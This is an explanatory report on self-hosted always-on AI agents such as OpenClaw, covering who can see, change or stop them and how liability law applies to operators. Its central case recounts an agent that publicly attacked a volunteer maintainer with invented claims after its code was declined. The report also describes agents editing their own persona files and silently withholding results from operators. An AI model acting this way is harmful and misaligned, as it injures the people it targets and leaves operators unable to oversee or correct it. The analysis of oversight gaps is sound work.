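# Always-on AI agents run by many independent operators: who answers for them and who can oversee them

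## What always-on agents are and who controls each part of them

An always-on AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to a person's accounts, files and devices, and keeps running between that person's messages. An ordinary chatbot produces text only when someone types to it, but an always-on agent also acts on timers and events, so it can send an email or run a command while nobody is at the keyboard. Since early 2026, very large numbers of people have run such agents on their own computers or on rented servers. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and permissions, and can change or stop it. Each operator independently chooses the model, permissions and instructions.

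The best-known program for running always-on agents is OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw is the example here because its manual is public and unusually detailed.

### The parts of a self-hosted agent

A self-hosted agent runs on a computer or rented server that the operator controls, even when the language model runs in a company's data centre. Some operators use a laptop or a small machine at home, while others rent servers. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* ran its agents on virtual machines from the hosting company Fly.io, using a tool that starts each one with a single command.

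The gateway is the part that stays running. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as one process per machine that holds the agent's connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. The operator writes to the agent through these services, much as they would to any other contact. Phones and other computers can connect to the gateway and give it access to their camera, screen recording or location. If the gateway crashes, the operating system's service manager can restart it.

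The gateway has no language ability of its own. It sends text to a model the operator chooses and carries out the instructions that come back. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026), the setup program searches the machine for existing AI access. It can reuse a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in, accept a paid access key, or find a model already installed locally. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the company that made it. Running one locally affects oversight because the agent need not send that company any data.

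One operator's agent differs from another's largely in its folder of text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists by name. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md records the operator's preferences and current projects. The agent keeps its notes in MEMORY.md and daily logs. The software loads the instruction and persona files at the start of every session because the model retains nothing between sessions on its own.

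The agent can rewrite these files, including the ones that govern its behaviour. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the persona file that new installations start from, ends with an invitation for the agent to update it. The template also includes a request to tell the user about any change and an instruction to check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". Both are text that the model receives, and the agent can delete them. The operator can set firmer limits in the gateway's settings by withholding tools or confining commands to a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the machine. Those settings and the agent's credentials are outside the workspace folder.

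Skills define what the agent can execute (TechRadar, *What are OpenClaw Skills?*). Each skill is a package of instructions, often with code, for a particular job such as handling a calendar. Operators can install skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. They can also bypass the marketplace by installing from a Git repository or a local folder, as OpenClaw's *Skills* documents. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that skills have broad access to the local system. After several malicious campaigns early in 2026, ClawHub began to scan skills and block downloads of those it flags. It can also delete a skill and ban the account that published it.

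### One heartbeat, from timer to outside action

Two kinds of timer make the agent always-on. One, the heartbeat, starts a model turn at a fixed interval to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour when the operator signs in through an Anthropic account. The heartbeat runs around the clock by default.

Suppose an operator has installed an email skill and, following the manual's example, added a check for urgent email to the heartbeat checklist. At 02:00 the gateway's timer goes off. The gateway skips the turn if the agent is busy with other work, the checklist is blank, or there is no address at which to reach the operator. If none of these applies, it sends the model a standard prompt with the checklist appended, along with the usual instruction files and, unless the operator has chosen otherwise, the full history of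 the main conversation. OpenClaw estimates that history at around 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

The model returns a request to read the inbox. The gateway runs the email skill and sends the contents back. One message is from a client who wants to move a morning meeting, and the model then outputs a request to send a reply accepting the new time. If the operator's settings permit that tool, the gateway sends the email from the operator's account. The agent has then agreed to move the meeting while the operator was asleep, and the client may not know that an agent was involved.

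The turn then ends with either an alert, which the gateway sends to the operator as a direct message, or a code meaning that nothing needs attention, in which case the operator receives nothing. The operator may also receive nothing when the agent has done something, because a setting lets the model report a meaningful result and mark it as silent. That result becomes background for the next conversation. The browser interface hides heartbeat prompts and empty acknowledgements from the chat history, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. The model can also replace the checklist during the same turn, which changes what it will be instructed to do on later heartbeats.

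A scheduled job, or cron job, is a task set to run at a stated time. As OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains, the gateway stores these jobs in a database, and they survive a restart. When an operator has made much the same request several times, the agent offers to schedule it and restates the plan in plain words, such as a summary of overnight news every weekday at seven. After the operator confirms once, the agent runs the job immediately as a test, and from then on the job runs without a new instruction. The software notifies the operator when a job fails and disables it after repeated errors, but it does neither when a job runs without errors and harms somebody.

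OpenClaw's defaults have become more cautious during 2026. In January, the standard prompt told the agent to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check up on its human now and then, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). In a May copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, heartbeat messages went to nobody unless the operator chose a destination. By October, the prompt told the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, alerts went to the operator, and the operator had to ask for proactive behaviour. An agent on an older version keeps the older behaviour, and any operator can replace the prompt.

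### From Warelay to a foundation

Steinberger released the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected on trademark grounds, so Steinberger renamed the software Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Much of the public first heard of it that week through Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

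OpenAI does not own OpenClaw, though accounts of who does have differed since Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was moving to OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that the project would live in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger described the same plan and added that OpenAI was already a sponsor. According to Red Hat, a software company that joined as a founding member, the foundation launched in July. It is an American 501(c)(3) non-profit, and OpenClaw's launch announcement lists OpenAI among its major donors and names the University of Michigan as the largest. Some of the confusion may come from a different product, an agent platform for businesses that OpenAI developed and then donated to the foundation, according to September news relayed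 in Simplify's company profile, *OpenClaw Foundation*.

Whoever legally owns the project, Steinberger still makes the decisions, "especially the technical ones", according to the foundation's announcement. He also leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. An OpenAI employee therefore has the final say over the defaults of software that works with every model company's models. The MIT licence limits this influence, since anyone may copy and alter the code.

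Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. As of early December, the newest release appears to be OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, which added discovery of installed skills and full backups. The main rival is Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research. OpenClaw's manual compares the two and includes a guide for people switching from Hermes. Hermes works in a similar way. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat fires inside an existing conversation once that conversation is idle, while each scheduled job starts a new session. Hermes also runs a gateway. If the gateway fails in the middle of a turn, the software cannot determine which outside actions had already taken effect, a limit that Nous Research acknowledges and that any such design faces. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs its agents in containers that separate them from the rest of the machine. Other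 firms build directly on OpenClaw, including NVIDIA with NemoClaw and Microsoft with Scout.

### How many agents are running

Outsiders cannot count always-on agents, and the available numbers measure other things. The largest is the "4.5 million new claws being born every week" in the foundation's July announcement, which does not define a claw. The figure might cover installations, individual agents or short-lived copies created by automated tests. It probably does not count new users, because ten weeks at that rate would add 45 million people.

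Download counts are firmer, though they don't equal the number of people either. In early May 2026 the security company Snyk recorded 1,598,993 weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a tracker of coding agents, shows that daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about one million to between 13 and 46 million for one week that spring and then fell straight back, a pattern typical of automated traffic. Frequent updates also inflate OpenClaw's count. Before version 2.0 the project shipped 106 updates in 230 days, so an operator who fetched each one through npm would account for about three downloads a week. However, the count misses installations that come by another route or from a cached copy.

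GitHub stars are the most quoted number but the least informative. OpenClaw had 247,000 on 2 March and about 353,800 by early May. A star means that someone with a GitHub account bookmarked or applauded the project, so stars are fair evidence of attention among programmers. They don't show whether those people installed the software or still run it, or how many agents they run, and the count leaves out users without a GitHub account.

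Counting agents by their output does not work either. Amplifying's *OpenClaw* reports no detectable public code contributions provably made by OpenClaw, but such contributions can be identified only if the agent has its own bot account or is credited. The available evidence supports large-scale installation but is not enough to count active operators.

### Agents that one company runs

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse offer much of the same convenience as OpenClaw, but with control divided differently. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. CNA reported in October 2026, in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Meta can count these accounts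 because it runs the service, while nobody can produce a similar count for OpenClaw.

The same fact lets such a company oversee its agents. It holds the records of every instance and the account behind each one. It can change the behaviour of all of them in an afternoon, suspend one user, or switch off the whole product. It may not use these powers well, but an injured person or a regulator knows whom to contact.

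A single firm can offer both cloud-based and locally run agents. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can run scheduled tasks in the cloud, where they continue while the user's computer is off, or in a desktop version that runs on the user's own machine and needs it switched on. For the user, the difference is mostly one of convenience, but it matters for oversight because it determines who can turn off the timer that starts the tasks.

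### Who can see, change and stop what

At least seven parties hold these powers over a self-hosted agent. The table follows from the design described above and assumes that each party acts within its ordinary role.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Messages, files, settings and transcripts of their own agents, if they look | Model, permissions, instructions, skills and timers | The whole agent, by shutting down the gateway or withdrawing its accounts |
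| Model company | Text sent to its model and the replies, including requested actions; nothing when the agent uses another firm's model or a local one | The model's training, and the filters and terms of its service | Access to its own service, after which the operator can switch models |
| Agent-software maintainers | Code, bug reports and marketplace listings; transcripts stay on the operator's machine | Defaults and safeguards in later releases | New downloads of the software and of ClawHub skills, but not a copy already running |
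| Skill authors | Usually nothing, unless the skill sends data back to them | Instructions and code in later versions of their skill | Distribution of their own skill |
| Hosting company | The customer's account and the server's network traffic | The terms and network limits of the server | The rented server; it has no role when the agent runs at home |
| Services where the agent acts | What the agent's account does on that service | What that account may do there | That account, on that service only |
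| Third parties | The email, post or transaction that reaches them | Nothing in the agent | Contact with themselves, at most, by blocking or complaining |

To oversee an agent, someone must know that it is doing harm, know whose agent it is, and be able to alter or halt it. A person who receives a harmful message knows about the harm but often can neither identify whose agent sent it nor stop the agent. A service can suspend the account that sent the message, but the gateway keeps running and may hold accounts on other services. The model company can read the request that produced the message but may be unable to tell from the text alone that the recipient never consented. If the company cuts off access, the operator can connect a different model.

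Operators come closest, since they know which agents are theirs and can shut them down completely. They may lack the first element, because an agent that works through the night is useful because its operator doesn't have to watch it, and by default the model's own output determines which results reach the operator. Operators also can't control each other's agents, so when many agents act on the same people or the same website, no party sees the whole group. Some party in the table holds each power that oversight requires, but no party can be relied on to hold enough of them when an agent does harm.

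## One case in full: the agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. The agent's operator was unknown until an anonymous person came forward about a week later. The four posts Shambaugh wrote during these events remain the main source on the case.

### From a refused code change to a personal attack

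Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and a maintainer accepts or closes each one. As Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of the four posts, coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required every change to have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

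Longterm Wiki's timeline dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January and its pull request to 10 February. The request answered an open suggestion to replace one array function with a faster equivalent. According to a post on the agent's own blog, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the first attempt replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed the project's automated checks almost at once, because the replacement handles some arrays differently. A revised version changed three files and, by the agent's measurements, cut the operation's running time by 36%.

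Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the project had set this task aside for human newcomers. He had found the speed-up himself, and he spent longer writing it up so that a beginner could learn from it than the fix would have taken. Shambaugh wrote in the second post that the maintainers would not have merged the code anyway, because they later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines.

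The agent then searched Shambaugh's contribution history and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its website, which GitHub also hosted. The attack mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, saying the project had merged Shambaugh's 25% speed-up but refused the agent's 36% one. It attributed the refusal to insecurity and prejudice, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's log of the episode, lists the commands behind each step. The agent posted a link to the attack under the closed request, found the address was wrong, deleted the comment and posted it again. The next steps listed in the log included watching for Shambaugh's response and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

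Shambaugh replied in the thread that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see what happened. The agent apologized there and on its blog. It left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on 12 February (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, because readers knew which organisation to blame and could press it for a correction. By contrast, nobody had yet come forward as the operator of MJ Rathbun.

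### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh quotes much of it in the fourth post. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own data, and the agent had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw all of the agent's activity.

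The agent worked mostly from scheduled jobs. The operator told it to create and manage these jobs itself, and to use them to check mentions, find projects, open pull requests and answer comments. The agent also had to blog often so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. As a result, the operator saw what the agent had written only when the public could see it too. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

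The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line in Shambaugh's reproduction reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding denials suggest that a "not" is missing. The operator said that after the agent passed on complaints about its behaviour, they replied only that it should act more professionally.

The statement included the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The file opened by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, to call things out and not to stand down when right. Its one stated rule forbade being obnoxious and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. OpenClaw's current template includes an instruction to check with someone before publishing, but this file had none. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with no instruction to do harm and none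 of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Outside evidence supports some of this account, though little of it bears on the operator's own conduct.

| Operator's account | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on OpenClaw | The agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent before the dispute |
| Scheduled jobs drove its work on GitHub | Public records show activity at regular intervals, day and night |
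| The personality file is genuine | The agent's blog carried a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could write to that blog |
| It ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts | The GitHub account is visible; the rest is the operator's word |
| Models from several companies took turns | Operator's word only |
| The operator supervised very little | Comments from the agent's account mention guidance only after the attack; no transcript is public |
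| The operator neither ordered nor read the attack | Operator's word only |

The comments from the agent's account don't quite match the operator's version. One refers to instructions to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting tokens on arguments, which goes beyond a single remark about professionalism. Shambaugh gave that comment little weight because it also includes a claim that the agent deployed itself.

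### How autonomous the agent was

After Shambaugh asked publicly for help analysing the agent's activity, a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Shambaugh extended the data and found one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The code change, the attack and the apology all fell within it, with the attack eight hours in. A person couldn't keep typing at regular intervals for that long, so this is good evidence that software was producing the activity. It doesn't rule out the operator's involvement, because a one-line message to the agent takes seconds and leaves no trace on GitHub. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so the result mostly reflected when American users were online.

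After the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are the judgements of one person, who was well informed but was also the victim. The first explanation fits the speed of the research and the long posts, which came too quickly for a person working by hand. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. But the operator was anonymous, waited six days and had reason to play down their own part. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thought opportunistic outsiders were more likely to be responsible.

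Even in the scenario given 75%, it is unclear who wrote the personality file. Some lines have a human's spelling mistakes, others read like a model's output, and OpenClaw agents can rewrite the file. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech were added, but mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh's best guess was that the operator started the file, the agent edited it, and the operator monitored the result only loosely.

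Other people doubted from the start that the agent had acted autonomously. Willison noted scepticism on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack differed so much in tone from the rest of the blog. The operator's statement did not settle the matter, and it supported the sceptics' case in one respect by proving that a human could post to the blog.

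Feenberg's objection is the hardest to answer. The transcripts on the virtual machine would show what the operator typed, but the operator has released only selected remarks. The model companies may hold the text sent to them, but outsiders don't know which companies they were.

Shambaugh argued throughout his posts that it matters little whether a person ordered the attack or the agent began it without being told to, because targeted harassment now takes little effort either way. That is true for the next victim, but the difference matters a lot when deciding who should be held responsible. In the first case a person used a tool to attack somebody, and in the second a person left a machine running without watching it.

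### What each party knew and did

The operator had the most power and, by their own account, used almost none of it. They had set the agent up to publish under its own name without approval, and after the attack they knew about the complaints because the agent relayed them. They could have taken down the post, revoked the agent's access to GitHub or switched off the virtual machine, each within minutes. This contradicts the claim, in a comment from the agent's account, that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. The agent ran for six more days, and the statement gives no reason for the delay. Shambaugh suspected that the operator was too curious about the experiment to end it.

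A model company could have known about the attack only if its model was in use that night. Rotating between models would have hidden the agent's wider pattern of behaviour from that company, but probably not the attack itself, because the model had to receive the research and produce the text. The company's model could have refused. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites, although a request for an essay against discrimination might well get through. If the operator ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, no company saw anything. Shambaugh's posts record no action by any model company before or after the attack.

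GitHub hosted the agent's account, the pull request and the attack, so it could see more of the agent's public conduct than any other company. Unlike Shambaugh, it also had whatever registration and connection records existed for the account, though these may not identify a person. It could have removed the page or suspended the account, though suspension would have stopped the agent's work only on GitHub. The agent kept working there for days after the story became widely known, which suggests that GitHub did not step in.

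The agent may not have run on a hosting company's server. In the passages Shambaugh quotes, the operator mentions a virtual machine but doesn't say whether it ran on a rented server or a home computer. A file path in the agent's log points to a Linux system, which fits either. If a hosting company was involved, it could have shut down the server, but nobody outside knew which company to contact.

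Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent, but not whose it was. He could close its request, ban its account from the project and reply in public. He closed the request and replied, but did not ban the account. He then asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary. To screen out impostors, he asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. He was unusually well prepared, because he had experimented with coding agents, removed his personal details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had time to publish a rebuttal quickly. He doubted that the next thousand targets would be as ready.

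### What happened afterwards

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent stopped soon after the statement appeared. Sysdig's *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* reports that before stopping, the agent posted more details of its configuration under a title about the lights going out. Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. The attack had stayed online after the agent's apology, which he took as a sign that no operator was paying attention. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page lists the case as incident 1373, with the word "allegedly" in its title.

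The operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. Sysdig's writer and many others did not consider this an apology. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. He called instead for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable. The operator did not give a name and faced criticism only as the person behind MJ Rathbun.

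## The view that the person who runs the agent should answer for it

The first argument for holding operators responsible is that they control their agents. An operator chooses which accounts an agent can use and whether it needs approval before it posts, and can shut it down within minutes. The operator also gets the benefit, such as a sorted inbox or regular code fixes, while the harm may fall on a stranger who never agreed to the risk. Operators who don't have to answer for that harm have little reason to read what their agents send or to withhold risky permissions, and some will keep running agents that do more harm than good.

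Employers already have a similar responsibility, since a business generally answers for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. If a business could avoid this liability by giving the same work to software, it would have a legal incentive to switch even when the software did the work less safely.

Operator responsibility would also help victims who cannot prove that the operator ordered the harm. Outsiders never established, for example, whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh. If operators had to pay either way, victims could claim compensation without proving this. Existing law offers several routes towards that result, which differ in what the victim has to prove.

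### Agency law and negligence

Under agency law, one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal by those acts. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that OpenClaw closely fits the traditional civil-law version of this idea. The operator delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the resulting emails and transactions take effect in the operator's name.

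American common law offers less support for the comparison. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, only a person can be an agent. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way the user did not expect.

Classifying the agent as an instrument can work against the operator. An employer may avoid liability for an employee who acted for purely private ends. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a California decision that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault. An operator might likewise argue that a coding agent is acting outside its job when it attacks somebody. That argument fails if the agent is an instrument, because an instrument has no job to act outside. The victim must still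 prove whatever fault the wrong requires.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) want to keep the useful part of agency law without making software a legal person. Under their proposal, courts would weigh factors to decide when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional under a given legal rule. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, courts could then attribute the conduct to developers, integrators or users, so this approach does not by itself single out the operator.

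A court can decide a negligence claim without settling what an agent is, because the claim concerns the operator's own carelessness. Under existing California law, as summarised in a California Legislature (2025) analysis, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. American judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. For an always-on agent, the precaution might be an approval step before public posts or a daily check of the logs.

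The victim has to show what a reasonable operator would have done, which is hard because most people have been running these agents for less than a year and there are few settled customs. The harm must also have been foreseeable. Hawthorne (2026), in the legal news service Law360, noted that leaders of prominent AI companies had recently said that agents may take unauthorised actions despite the most sophisticated safeguards, and that third parties may suffer. After such warnings, an operator would struggle to argue that unauthorised actions in general are unforeseeable. But a careful operator can also cite the warnings in their defence, because harm that occurs despite the best safeguards is weak evidence of carelessness.

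### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator pays for harm the agent causes even after taking every reasonable precaution. Two old legal doctrines offer analogies. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a dog is traditionally liable without fault only if they knew or had reason to know that this dog was unusually dangerous. A person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, is liable in much the same way as the keeper of a wild animal.

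The dog rule would apply to an operator who keeps an agent running after it has attacked someone, but it fits less well before the first attack. An agent's tendencies can also change suddenly if the operator switches models or the agent edits its persona file, so its clean record is less reassuring than a dog's.

The explosives rule is a poor match for most agents. American courts generally apply it only to uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Agents mostly threaten money, data and reputations, and they become more common every month. A court would have to stretch the doctrine to cover them, but a legislature could impose strict liability by statute, as California did when it made dog owners liable for bites regardless of the dog's past behaviour.

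Strict liability makes operators pay for all the harm their agents cause, which gives them a reason to ask whether an always-on agent needs to wake so often, or to run at all. An agent on OpenClaw's default heartbeat wakes 48 times a day, and something could go wrong each time. Under negligence, an operator who takes reasonable care owes nothing, however much the agent does. The drawback of strict liability is that careful people pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may put some of them off useful and mostly harmless agents.

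### Agents without intentions, and agents as trustees

Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that liability often depends on the wrongdoer's state of mind in areas such as freedom of speech, copyright and criminal law. Current AI agents don't have intentions in the way that people do. If the law requires intent and the operator didn't intend the result either, using AI could become a way to avoid liability.

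Ayres and Balkin would close the gap with objective standards that other parts of the law already use. A court can presume that actors intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can ignore intention and apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the people and organisations that design, deploy and use AI programs, not to the programs themselves. A court can also examine the decision to use AI at all. Their proposal therefore supports holding operators liable, but not only operators, and they focus mainly on AI companies.

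Ma compares an always-on agent to a trustee because its authority is continuous. An ordinary agent might receive one errand, but a trustee holds standing authority, exercises discretion and owes loyalty to a beneficiary, who may never have authorised the arrangement. Ma argues that OpenClaw has something like each of these features but lacks what makes a trustee answerable. It owns no assets, nobody can sue it, and its duty of loyalty is only a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives.

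Because those parts are missing, responsibility returns to the operator. American trust law also requires trustees who delegate to take care in choosing the delegate, setting the limits of the job and reviewing the work from time to time. This rule seems to fit an operator better than Ma's comparison fits the software. An operator could meet such a standard without reading every message. However, a trustee owes these duties to the beneficiary, and someone whom the agent defames is not a beneficiary. The trustee comparison is therefore more useful for working out what operators may expect from their agents than what they owe to strangers.

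### An operator who never read the post

Suppose an always-on agent publishes a post that falsely accuses a named person of fraud. The operator gave it a blog and let it publish without approval, and never read the post. Defamation law has its own rules on fault, which limit the victim's legal options.

US law largely rules out strict liability for defamation. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability without fault for defaming a private person, a rule that later decisions tied to matters of public concern. A private victim can rely on negligence, since a careless act that communicates a falsehood to others can count as publishing it. The claim would be fairly strong against an operator who told the agent to blog often, call people out and not ask first, but weak against one who set up an agent to manage a calendar and had no reason to expect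 it to start a blog.

A public figure must meet a higher standard, proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Recklessness requires that the defendant had serious doubts about the statement. An operator who never read the post had no doubts about it, so inattention becomes a defence. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, but merely letting an agent run without reading its posts may not qualify.

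Ayres and Balkin are concerned with this kind of gap. They argue that the state-of-mind rules in defamation exist so that people are not frightened out of public debate, and a program cannot be frightened. The argument is persuasive for the agent's own output but less so for the operator, a person who may well stop using an agent to publish if every error could lead to a lawsuit. Courts would have to decide whether a post that no human wrote or read deserves the same protection as human speech.

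English law makes it easier for the victim to bring a claim, because a claimant need not prove carelessness. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a person who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement has a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. An operator who switched off approvals and never checked the blog would struggle to show reasonable care, even if they could meet the other condition.

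The operator's position worsens once a complaint arrives, whatever a court would decide about the original post. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court held that a jury could find tavern owners responsible for a defamatory message on a washroom wall because their bartender had left it up after a complaint. An operator who learns of complaints about the post and leaves it online, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, is in a similar position. A court that accepted the agency comparison could also treat the operator's silence as ratification, meaning approval after the fact.

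### What California and the British regulators have said

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026. The section has no exception for private individuals, so it applies to someone running OpenClaw on a laptop at home as well as to a company.

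The text does not make operators automatically liable for harm their agents cause. It creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence, defamation or some other recognised wrong. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

In the case of the unread post, the operator could not defend against the claim by saying that the agent acted alone. They could argue that no reasonable person would have expected a calendar agent to accuse anyone of fraud, or that the model company was partly at fault. The first argument comes close to the forbidden defence, because an agent's independence is often what made its behaviour hard to foresee, so courts will have to distinguish the two.

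Four British regulators take a similar position on existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how current rules apply to personal AI agents. According to Poultney (2026) in Law360, its message is that organisations that deploy autonomous agents remain responsible for their use and for complying with the law.

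That message is about organisations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the statement urges businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible when something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. On 16 November the regulators followed it with the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), which tells ministers what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market. A week later Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promised data protection guidance for organisations in spring 2027. The person using a personal agent appears in this work mainly as a consumer whom firms must protect. When that person runs the agent on their own server and it harms a stranger, the regulators' principle is of little help to the stranger, who has to rely on ordinary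 civil law.

Proposals elsewhere also focus on businesses. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the bill could make builders of agents, and businesses that run them, civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something. The article also describes a major AI company's contract terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms decide which of the two companies bears the loss, but an injured third party has not agreed to them.

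Das (2026) reports in *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* that an Indian industry guide links liability to self-hosting. The guide warns enterprises that control over the architecture removes their "external liability shield", because they probably become the main legal owner of both the infrastructure and the agent's behaviour. It also rejects treating liability as a choice between the user organisation and its suppliers.

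### Private operators under European law

The EU AI Act largely exempts people who run agents for private purposes. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons from the obligations of deployers when they use AI in a purely personal non-professional activity. The exemption depends on the activity, not on where the agent runs, so an operator whose agent reschedules a client's meeting is using it professionally even if it runs on a computer at home.

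The exemption in Article 2(10) covers deployers, but someone who assembles an agent for their own use might also be a provider. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use". A private person can therefore be a provider in principle, and the exemption would not remove a provider's duties.

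Ordinary set-up probably doesn't make an operator a provider under the Act. Choosing a model and writing a persona file look more like configuring a product than developing one, and a private assistant usually carries nobody's trademark. Treating every such choice as development would also leave little of the Act's exemption for private users. Still, one can reasonably argue that many operators are providers, because they turn the parts into a working AI system by connecting a model to the gateway, and they decide what that system is for. A person who writes their own agent software and uses it to deal with the public under a name of their choosing comes much closer to being a provider.

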